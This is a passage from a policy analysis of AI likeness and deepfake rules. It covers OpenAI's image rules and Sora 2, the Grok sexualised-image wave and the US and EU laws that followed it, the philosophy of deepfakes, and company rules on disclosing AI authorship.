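By July the company had added a rule about edits. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to edit images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. A user could therefore get a portrait of a senator by typing the senator's name, but needed the senator's consent to upload an official photograph and change the lighting. The rule makes more sense for private people. ChatGPT can't draw someone's neighbour from a name, so the neighbour needs protection from edits to uploaded photographs much more than a place on an opt-out list.

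### Sora 2 and permission

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach to video. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, a model that generated video with sound, and an app for sharing the results. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed through "cameos", a feature that let users add their own likeness to the app and control who used it. ChatGPT's image rules had in effect treated public figures as consenting unless they opted out. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) attributes the tighter policies for video to its greater realism and the addition of motion and audio. The Sora rule therefore depended on consent, but part of the reason for it was the effects of the videos.

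During the invitation-only release, OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop users from making videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. Cranston went to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and on 20 October 2025 they issued a joint statement with OpenAI, two talent agencies and the agencies' trade association. In the statement, published as SAG-AFTRA's *Association of Talent Agents, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency also Join*, OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints. All the signatories also backed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of people. The rule itself did not change, because OpenAI had required living people to opt in from the start.

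The performers' complaint was only partly about deception. Before the statement, United Talent Agency had objected to any use of its clients' likenesses without consent, credit or compensation (MPR News, 2025). Labeling Cranston's likeness as AI-generated would have met none of those demands.

Dead people had no such protection. The system card ruled out generating public figures from text and made no exception for dead ones, but users could still make videos of dead public figures doing almost anything. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* mentions videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, and others of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of her father and told them, "You're not making art." King's daughter Bernice wrote, "Please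 stop."

In mid-October OpenAI paused all depictions of King at his estate's request. It acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that "public figures and their families should ultimately have control", according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). Other estates could ask for the same treatment, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*. OpenAI therefore required living people to opt in but allowed depictions of the dead unless their heirs opted out.

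Rosenberg objects in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that this leaves families to search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal, when OpenAI could have prevented it. The criticism seems right about the grocery-store videos, which a rule against degrading depictions would have blocked without anyone sending a letter. The pause blocked more than such a rule would have, since it also stopped a teacher from making a respectful video of King's speeches.

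On 23 March 2026, OpenAI loosened the rule for living people by letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends. Users had to attest that the people pictured had agreed, so the safeguard depended on the user's word. The change hardly mattered, because OpenAI announced the next day that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app", as Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported. The app closed in April. OpenAI also dropped its plans for video inside ChatGPT, according to Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026).

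### Confusing authenticity

OpenAI's usage policies still apply to everything else it offers. The privacy section of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule had the same wording in November 2025, and the revision that took effect in November 2026 dealt with other matters, such as using OpenAI's models to train rivals.

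The clause applies only if an output uses a real person's likeness without their consent and could confuse people about what is authentic. On its face, the clause is not origin-based, because AI origin is not one of these conditions and a freelance photo editor should turn down the same work.

The word "authenticity" makes this less certain. It could mean that the event happened, that the person took part, or that a camera recorded it. A realistic generated picture of a school visit that a senator really made would be like the Evin Prison video, true about the event but not a recording of it. If authenticity means that a camera recorded the event, the clause forbids the picture, and AI origin matters after all. The word "could" also makes the clause broad, since almost any realistic picture could confuse somebody scrolling quickly.

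The clause applies only when all its conditions are met, so it misses some of the cases that caused the trouble. A video of King shoplifting under a large moving watermark may confuse nobody, so the clause would allow it, although his family would object just as much. Consent also lifts the ban even when the video harms someone other than the person who consented. For example, a senator could approve a fake video of their own arrest to win sympathy before a vote. OpenAI would have to stop that under its separate bans on deceit and political campaigning.

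The company's contract terms are stricter. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid users to reproduce "the likeness of any person without express consent and all necessary rights", whether or not the result is deceptive. Read literally, this rule covers only the features that accept images and videos from the user, so it keeps the July 2025 distinction between typing a name and uploading a photograph. It would forbid turning an uploaded snapshot of a senator into an obvious cartoon, which the clause in the usage policies would allow.

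The same terms cover Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates a synthetic voice from a written description. Customers may not use it to reproduce a real person's voice without express consent, and they must make clear that the speech is AI-generated. The disclosure rule is origin-based because it applies even if the voice resembles nobody, and it would not apply to a human voice actor reading the same script.

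OpenAI's *Text to speech* says that customers who want to copy a voice from a recording must also submit a recording of its owner reading a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice". The request fails if the reading departs from the script. OpenAI's guide for developers asks for no consent recording when a customer creates a voice from a description, though it warns that other people may generate similar voices. A customer who describes a famous singer's rasp and accent carefully enough might therefore get close to the singer's voice without having to show consent. The ban on reproducing a real voice would still apply, but someone would have to notice the resemblance to enforce it.

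OpenAI's image testing has meanwhile moved towards judging what images do. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a change from matching pictures against a list of categories to judging the real risk of a harmful result. An automated grader reviewed 3,112 images generated from prompts designed to break the rules and judged that 685 broke them. The company's checks missed 27 of those 685. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the next version, includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things the safeguards should catch. "Compromising" suggests harm, but "fabricated" could describe any generated picture of a real person, including a flattering one.

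### Four requests

The table shows how the rules apply to four requests: a flattering portrait of a senator, a clearly labeled parody of the senator, a realistic photograph of an arrest that never happened, and a dead singer promoting a soft drink. For Sora, each request is for a video. The 2026 column uses the likeness clause in the usage policies.

| Request | DALL-E 2, July 2022 | ChatGPT images, 2025 | Sora 2, late October 2025 | Likeness clause, 2026 |
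|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering portrait | No | Yes, unless the senator opts out | Only if the senator opts in | Yes, if nobody could take it for a photograph |
| Labelled parody | No | Yes, unless the senator opts out | Only if the senator opts in | Probably yes |
| False arrest photograph | No | Not to mislead people or harm the senator | Only if the senator opts in | No, unless the senator consents |
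| Dead singer in an advertisement | No | Yes, with no clear rule for estates | Yes, unless the estate objects | Not if it looks like a real endorsement |

In 2022 the four requests got the same answer because they all involved a public figure. The 2025 rules came closest to separating the false arrest from the others, but they relied partly on the user's purpose, which an assistant often can't see. A director might want the arrest photograph as a film prop, and someone running a smear campaign could make the same request in the same words. It is safer to make the prop visibly fictional, for instance by using an invented senator, unless the request gives good reason to do otherwise.

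Sora's rule for living people went back to treating a portrait of a senator and a fake scene of the senator's arrest alike, as DALL-E's had, except that the senator could now consent to either. This protects people well from forgery but works poorly for parody, because hardly any politician will agree to be ridiculed.

The singer gets the least consistent treatment. An effects-based rule would depend on whether the advertisement makes people think the singer endorsed the drink, and a caption could correct that impression. The heirs would still object that a company was selling drinks with their mother's face and paying them nothing. According to Rosenberg, most American states recognise some version of a right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their identity. The 2026 clause requires the singer's own consent, which a dead singer can't give, and doesn't specify whether an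 estate can give it instead.

### Consent as a trigger of its own

The boxer and influencer Jake Paul, who later announced that he was an investor in OpenAI, voluntarily added his likeness to Sora. Users generated clips of him doing absurd things, which got more than a billion views in six days. If he had never agreed, the same clips, made by the same AI and seen by the same people, would have broken Sora's rule. So a rule can depend on consent, separately from whether AI made the output and how it affects the audience.

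It is harder to show that consent is a separate rationale. Someone who thinks only harm matters can reply that an unwilling Paul would have been humiliated, while the real one had fun and gained publicity. On this view, permission matters only as evidence about harm. Cranston's case also fits this view fairly well, because free copies of an actor could take work away from the actor.

A harmless case tests the harm view better. Suppose someone makes a video of Cranston wishing their aunt a happy birthday, labels it as AI, shows it only to her and deletes it. Cranston loses no work, since the aunt's family would never have hired him, and he never finds out. Many people would still think he should have had a say. A defender of the harm view can call the loss of control a harm, but then every unauthorised picture is harmful by definition, and the word no longer distinguishes the birthday video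 from the false arrest. It is clearer to treat control over one's likeness as a separate reason for restricting such videos, and a fairly weak one when nothing else is at stake.

That reason doesn't depend on AI either. Cranston could make the same complaint if a visual effects studio made a lifelike digital copy of him without AI, but he couldn't reasonably demand that every impressionist and cartoonist ask him first. A consent rule limited to lifelike replicas therefore passes the substitution test. Sora's rule was partly origin-based, because it covered any video that included a real person and so required permission for things that human satirists make without asking.

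Even where consent is a good reason for a rule, the person pictured can consent only for themselves, so their consent can't excuse deceiving viewers. When that person is dead, consent passes to relatives, whose interests are real but different. Bernice King can speak for her own distress and for the estate's property, but a historian doesn't need her approval to write something unflattering about her father, and it isn't obvious why someone making a documentary with AI should need it.

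A consent rule does the most damage to public criticism, because it lets the person being criticized decide whether to allow it. An assistant should probably require consent only before it copies someone's voice or puts a lifelike double of them in an advertisement, and should judge the parody of the senator by whether people are likely to believe it.

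## Sexual images of real people: Grok and the laws that followed

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned X. According to The Independent, the feature could make real people appear undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok's public account posted the results on X. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

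Those totals come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which also gives the two best estimates of how many were sexual. Reporters at The New York Times ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, judged 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which implies a total of about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

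The Center's sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With a count that small, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The criteria matter more than this margin of error. The Center counted a picture as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so not every picture in the 23,000 would meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Neither estimate measured consent, and Musk's bikini picture would fit the Center's criteria. Even a tenth of these numbers would be a huge amount of abuse for eleven days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023.

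### What X changed

X first blamed its users, with a spokesperson quoted by TechSpot warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January X limited image creation on the platform to paying users. This reduced the number of images, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. About a week later X stopped everyone from asking Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

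That is a proxy rule triggered by clothing, and it allows some harmful images and would block some harmless ones. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Read literally, the rule would also stop a woman from trying a bikini on a photograph of herself. The rule applied only to Grok's account on X, while Grok's own app and website went on making sexual content in private. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. It adds that in a stock market filing, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had taken over xAI, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

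Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. The European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. That case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

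### Harm without deception

Hardly anyone who saw these pictures on X can have thought they were real, because Grok's name was on every post. That is about as clear a disclosure as a labelling rule could require. A woman who found a sexualised picture of herself on 5 January told Grok to delete it and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission". She didn't complain that people would think it was real.

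A label removes some of the harm. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), the philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen describe how a convincing fake forces its victim to deny it, and perhaps to discuss matters she would never have chosen to raise. If everyone knows the picture is fake, she has less to deny. But her colleagues have still seen it, and strangers have still used her body for a public joke. By contrast, a clear label would have prevented most of the harm that the AI-made video of ruins in Haifa could do, because that harm depended on viewers taking the video for real footage.

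So a disclosure rule is wrong for sexual images, and AI origin isn't the right basis for refusing them either. If a stranger asks a human retoucher to make a classmate look naked in a photograph, the retoucher should refuse, even if the stranger promises to write "fake" across it. An assistant should refuse for the same reason.

### A law about images and a law about tools

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent. It covers authentic pictures and "digital forgeries", which it defines as intimate images that are made with AI, other software or any other technological means and that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Publishing either kind carries up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and up to three if the person is a child. If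 the person is an adult, the prosecution must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Threatening to publish a fake of an adult carries up to 18 months, compared with two years for a real picture. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove both kinds of image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

The Act is therefore close to a pure effects-based rule, though its definition of a forgery leaves some doubt about whether it covers labeled images. A defendant could argue that a reasonable person can easily tell a picture with "AI" stamped across it from an authentic one. Accepting that argument would be a bad result, since the stamp does so little to reduce the harm to the victim. The more natural reading is that the test concerns how realistically the picture shows the person.

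The European Union took the other approach with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added a ban on "nudification" systems to the AI Act. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban has no exception for labelled images.

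A company may not supply an AI system in the EU whose intended purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also applies to a general-purpose system if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. The regulation mentions refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible measures. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

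The table compares the two laws on five images of an adult who consented to none of them.

| Image | Take It Down Act | EU nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| Real nude photograph, leaked online | Covers it | Does not apply |
| Realistic nude made by hand in software without AI, then posted | Covers it | Does not apply |
| Realistic nude made with AI, posted with a label | Probably covers it | Applies to the tool |
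| Realistic nude made with AI, never shared | Does not apply | Applies to the tool |
| Clothed photograph altered to show an ordinary bikini | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last row matters because bikini pictures were so common in the Grok wave. The EU's regulation expressly excludes partly nude depictions that don't reveal intimate parts, and the American definition of an intimate image doesn't cover swimwear either. Many of the three million images in the Center's estimate would therefore fall outside both laws. An assistant's rule should go further than either law and consider the request's purpose. Helping a shopper try on swimwear is harmless, but the assistant should refuse a user who wants to put a named classmate in a bikini to embarrass her.

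### Why lawmakers single out the tool

The EU ban is origin-based under the substitution test, since a nude made by hand does the same damage and isn't banned. But its rationale is entirely about harm. The regulation describes such images as sexual violence and abuse, and warns that the systems "enable abuse at scale". A separate 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize publishing manipulated sexual images of someone without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, whether or not they were made with AI. So the ban on tools adds to a rule about images and doesn't have to cover every case itself.

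One reason to add it is that rules about publication take effect late. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The count includes more than images. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves live on a site, while 22 had a page showing their name and portrait or biography beside links to tools for making such images. Shultz and colleagues object that existing EU rules leave victims to find and report the images, and place the strictest duties on the largest platforms although most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore.

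Another reason is that AI makes sexual fakes easy to produce. People could make them with Photoshop for decades, but it took skill and time, which protected most people who weren't famous. Grok's output rose about fourteenfold when a popular platform made it easy and Musk advertised it. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an election fake made without AI would cost a few hundred dollars, and that price would put off most people who only want to humiliate a classmate.

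A ban also needs to leave legitimate uses alone, and this one affects few. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through the Parliament, described the apps as having "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That may not describe every user's motive, but it is hard to name a good use for a realistic nude of an identifiable person who hasn't agreed to it. The regulation allows for the most likely candidates by excluding cartoonish depictions and nudes in which no one is identifiable, and by making an exception for emergency medical treatment of patients who can't consent. A ban on all AI pictures of politicians would have to exempt far more innocent uses, which is why AI origin works better as part of the trigger here than it did in OpenAI's 2022 rule.

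The hardest objection to answer is that the tools are already widely available. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, two popular sites for sharing AI models, and found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people. Nearly all were on Civitai, and together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 that the researchers examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

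Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and worked from names, tags and descriptions, so they had to infer sexual purposes from words such as "porn" in a model's description. A download count also doesn't show what anyone did with the file. But Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found similar evidence in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, using data on more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from Civitai. About 15 percent of the add-on files that adapt a general model to a particular subject, or roughly 33,000, were made to copy a real person. The share of images that the site classed as unsuitable for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent at the end of 2024, though most of those may not show real people.

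A law about new products won't recall image models that people have already downloaded. Those models had been available for years, yet Grok's feature still led to a flood of sexual images on X. An assistant inside a popular app reaches people who would never have looked for a special model, so its refusals still prevent harm. Vergnolle worries instead that Europe keeps adding rules when it could enforce the ones it has. The open case against X gives her some support, but the Digital Services Act regulates platforms, and many nudification apps aren't part of one.

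### An image nobody else sees

X's restrictions and the Take It Down Act both focus on images that circulate. Philosophers disagree about whether circulation is what makes a sexual deepfake wrong, and they test the question with a deepfake that its maker never shows to anyone.

Carl Öhman's *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020) describes a tension between two common moral views. Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without consent, even for private use, but that a private sexual fantasy about the same person is normally permissible. Yet if nobody else ever sees the deepfake, it is hard to name a morally relevant difference between the two, since both are invented images based on the person's appearance. Öhman argues that we should consider deepfake pornography as a wider practice. One private deepfake considered by itself may be no worse than a fantasy,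 but the practice overwhelmingly uses women and helps reduce them to sexual objects, and a person who makes a sexual deepfake takes part in that.

This explains why the practice is bad, and the 96 percent figure supports its premise. It explains the complaint of the woman in the picture less well. She objects to what someone did to her, and she would presumably still object if men were targeted just as often.

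Adrienne de Ruiter's *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) centres on that complaint. She argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong, depending on whether the person shown would object, whether viewers are deceived and what the maker intended. The distinctive wrong is using someone's image or voice to portray them in a way they would object to, because face and voice are so closely tied to identity. On this view, an unshared picture can wrong the person it shows even if she never learns of it. However, a senator would also object to a good parody. De Ruiter can appeal to the satirist's intent, but people's claim over their likeness seems much stronger for sexual pictures than for political ones.

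In *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023), Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that distributing deepfake pornography violates a person's right not to have their social identity tampered with. This right rests on a person's interest in controlling their relations with other people. A picture that never leaves its maker's computer doesn't change how anyone else sees the person it depicts, so Story and Jenkins accept that making and viewing such a picture in private is worrying but may not be wrong in itself.

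Claire Benn disagrees in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (2025). She points out that filming two people who have agreed to have sex still requires their consent to being filmed. Consent to a sexual image is therefore separate from consent to what it shows, and can be required even when no sexual act took place. On her account, making the image without that consent wrongs the person, even if the maker never shares it.

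The laws divide in a similar way. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish or threaten to publish, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a picture and keeps it private. Britain has made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, which is close to Benn's position. The EU ban is in between. The AI Act exempts purely personal activity from its duties on users, so someone who makes one picture at home doesn't break the ban, but the company that supplied the tool may have broken it.

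The comparison with fantasy is weaker when an assistant makes the picture, because a fantasy involves nobody else, while the user is asking a company's product to make the image. The picture is also a file that someone could steal or its owner could post after a quarrel, and the assistant can't check a promise to keep it private. So even someone who agrees with Story and Jenkins has good reason to want the assistant to refuse. The dispute matters more for written stories, which are closer to fantasy because nobody could mistake them for a recording. If the wrong is in sharing the material, an assistant could write an erotic story about a film star for one reader, given some assurance that the reader wouldn't pass it on. If the wrong is in using a person sexually without their consent, the assistant should suggest an invented character.

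## Passing as a person: impersonation and undisclosed AI authorship

Labeling a sexual deepfake as AI-made does little for the woman it depicts, because the picture itself harms her. With text and conversation, the message itself may be polite, accurate and legal, and people often object only that a machine wrote or sent it and nobody said so.

Company policies tend to group very different acts under "impersonation". A swindler gets an assistant to write to a grandmother as her grandson and ask for bail money. A phone company names its chatbot Kevin and lets customers believe it is a person. A man asks an assistant for a letter of condolence, signs it and mails it.

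An effects-based rule against fraud is enough for the letter to the grandmother, because human swindlers do the same harm with the same words, and a human ghostwriter should refuse to draft it too. In Kevin's case, a human agent who let customers think he was human would not be deceiving them. A rule against a machine hiding that it is a machine therefore has to be origin-based, and the obvious form is a disclosure rule. The man with the condolence letter has hidden who chose the words, which people also do with human help. Whether that calls for any rule depends on what readers take a signature to mean.

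### What the companies forbid

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March, users could not "represent that output from the Services was human-generated when it is not". The clause remains, almost word for word, in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, and in OpenAI's *Education Terms*. It has no condition about deception, harm or audience. OpenAI lists it among examples of "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", but the same list includes using outputs to build competing models, so the heading is weak evidence of the rationale.

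Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), published on the same day, prohibited impersonating an individual, living or dead, without explicit disclosure, and claiming that generated content was created by a human. Both prohibitions applied only if the user did it "in order to deceive". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the current version, keeps that condition for both but forbids claiming that content was "created solely by a human". The word "solely" matters for mixed work, because someone who rewrites half of a chatbot's draft can truthfully say that a human created it, but not that a human did so alone.

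Anthropic has changed its wording the most. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade users to "impersonate a human by presenting results as human-generated", or to use results to convince people that they were communicating with a person. This single clause covered both the condolence letter and Kevin, and was listed under deceptive content, next to fake reviews and plagiarism. The *Usage Policy* (2024) moved the clause to a section on privacy and identity, and added a separate clause under misinformation about impersonating real entities and creating fake personas. The wording about "human-generated" results was still there in March 2026, when a monitoring service captured it for ConductAtlas' *AI Impersonation Prohibition*.

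They are gone from the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in effect since 12 November 2026. It forbids impersonating real people or creating fake personas in order to attribute content falsely, mislead audiences about its origin or convince people that they are interacting with a human. Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction are exempt. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. It also says the company gathered its scattered rules on deception into a new section after state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

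This is more than a clarification for the man with the letter. Read literally, the old clause covered him, but the new one doesn't, because he signed his own name and impersonated nobody. Anthropic also relaxed its rule for publishers. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that businesses that automatically generate and publish content no longer have to arrange human review and disclose the use of AI. Companies that offer consumers a chatbot must still tell them that it is AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Anthropic has therefore moved towards judging published text by whether it deceives, but its rule for conversation still depends on the fact that an AI is speaking.

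### "In order to deceive"

Suppose a novelist publishes an AI-written story as the diary of a lighthouse keeper, with a preface saying she found it in a trunk. Read literally, OpenAI's clause forbids this because the preface represents the output as human-generated. Google's probably doesn't, because readers of novels know that such prefaces are part of the fiction. Google also says it may make exceptions for artistic and scientific work, which could help a psychologist who needs to mislead volunteers about who wrote a poem and tells them the truth afterwards.

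How much more the qualifier excludes depends on what the deception must be about. If deceiving people about authorship is enough, the clause covers almost anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of authorship, and the qualifier excludes little beyond jokes and fiction. If the user must be trying to deceive people about something they will act on, such as a product's quality or a student's ability, the clause is much closer to an effects-based rule. Google doesn't specify which it means. The second reading seems better, because a technology company has little reason to police a small lie about who wrote a birthday verse.

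Even on that reading, the clause depends partly on the fact that AI made the work, because it doesn't cover someone who passes off her sister's work as her own. It also depends on the user's purpose, which an assistant often can't see, since a forger of historical documents might ask for the lighthouse keeper's diary in the same words as the novelist.

### Four signatures

Ghostwriting shows how broadly the clauses apply. Suppose four people each have an AI draft a text, then read it, sign or deliver it as their own, and never mention the AI. The table uses a strict reading, under which putting your name to a text counts as presenting it as human work.

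| Document | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, before 12 November 2026 | Anthropic, now | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence letter | Breach | Breach | No breach | Only if the sender falsely claims to have written it alone |
| Job application | Breach | Breach | Depends on the employer's rules | Only if the applicant falsely denies using AI |
| Student essay | Breach | Breach | Breach, unless the course allows it | Only if the student falsely claims sole authorship |
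| Politician's speech | Breach | Breach | No breach | Only if the politician falsely denies using AI |

The rule in the Google column also requires intent to deceive. The third column is based on another clause, which forbids users to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". Anthropic's earlier wording of that clause was narrower and referred to plagiarism and academic dishonesty.

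OpenAI probably doesn't want the result in the first column. Its terms make users the owners of what ChatGPT writes for them, and ownership would mean little if they couldn't sign an email it wrote. On a milder reading, a signature only means that the signer stands by the text, and a breach requires an express claim of human authorship. Most people would then be in the clear, but a man would still be in breach if his widowed friend asked whether he wrote the letter himself and he said yes to be kind.

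The four cases differ in what the reader relies on. A teacher reads an essay to find out what the student can do, and a hired human writer would defeat that purpose too. The rule against handing in such work therefore doesn't need to mention AI, and schools already had rules like it. An employer mostly relies on the facts in an application. A false claim to a degree is serious whoever wrote it, while borrowed sentences matter little unless the job involves writing. An audience relies on a politician to mean the speech and answer for it. Anthropic forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, but a speech that the candidate has read and chosen to give does come from the candidate.

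A condolence letter written by AI is a harder case, because part of the letter's meaning is that the sender tried to find the words. The reader can feel cheated even if every sentence is true. She might feel the same about a letter the sender had hired someone to write. A printed card avoids the problem because nobody supposes that the sender wrote the verse.

Very little of this gives an assistant reason to refuse. It should write the letter, preferably after asking what the dead man was like. If a student says the course forbids having an assistant write the essay, it should decline, as a decent tutor would, and offer to go through the student's own draft instead. But a general rule against drafting things that people might sign would rule out much of what assistants are for. People make false claims of authorship after the conversation ends, so a rule about them belongs in the usage policy,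 though it is hard to enforce because short texts can hardly carry a watermark.

### The listener's interest

The best argument for making an AI identify itself is that people adjust how they talk to whoever they think is there. They are patient with a clerk who sounds tired, confide in someone who seems to have had the same illness, and trust a promise partly because the person making it would be ashamed to break it. A customer who does any of this with an undisclosed AI is acting on a false belief about who they are talking to, even if the AI's answers about a phone bill are all correct and the customer loses no money. The customer would often want to know, and the company has chosen not to say.

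The argument also rests on accountability. A person who makes a promise can later explain it, apologise for it or lose a job over it. A chatbot can't bear blame in that way, so a customer who relies on its word needs to know to look for the people behind it. For high-risk advice, such as medical diagnosis, Anthropic requires both accountability and disclosure. A qualified person must review the advice and remain responsible for it, and the patient must be told that AI helped to produce it.

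The usual reply is that hidden authorship is old and mostly harmless. Politicians don't name their speechwriters, and call-centre workers read scripts that others wrote. If listeners have no right to know who wrote those words, it is hard to see why they should have a right to know when a language model did.

That reply works well for signed text but badly for conversation. The politician and the man with the letter have adopted the words, so each can be held responsible for them, whoever drafted them. In a conversation, a worker with a script can still hear that the caller is crying, skip the sales pitch or refuse to read out a lie. A caller who believes that a person is listening is therefore right, however little freedom the worker has. A caller who believes the same about Kevin is wrong, and that belief doesn't depend on whether the words are scripted.

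### What people do once they know

Experiments suggest that people care whether a human or an AI wrote the words they receive, though not always for good reasons. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies written by AI, some of which the researchers attributed to a human. They rated those replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also found a reply less supportive when they suspected, unprompted, that a human had used AI to help write it.

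AI wrote all the replies, so the quality of the writing can't explain the gap. Participants valued the thought that somebody had understood them, and for some of them that thought was false. This supports disclosure in conversation and explains the trouble with the condolence letter. It doesn't show that people are better off knowing, because those who believed a human had replied got more comfort, so the case for telling them has to rest on their interest in the truth.

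An older field experiment measured behaviour instead of ratings. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from human workers or voice chatbots. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. Those customers were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though its knowledge hadn't changed.

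One can read the drop in sales as a prejudice that cost customers a useful service, or as many people choosing not to buy from a machine once they knew it was one. Either way, a seller who discloses loses most of the sales, so it would be naive to leave disclosure to sellers. The result contrasts with the study by Gallegos and colleagues, in which labels on written policy arguments did not significantly change how persuasive they were. A customer on the telephone, unlike a reader weighing an argument, is also deciding whether to trust the caller. Both the technology and people's familiarity with it have changed since 2019, so the drop may be a different size today.

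### Robocalls

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. The Federal Communications Commission ruled on 8 February 2024 that those words cover voices generated by AI, less than three weeks after New Hampshire voters heard a clone of Joe Biden's voice.

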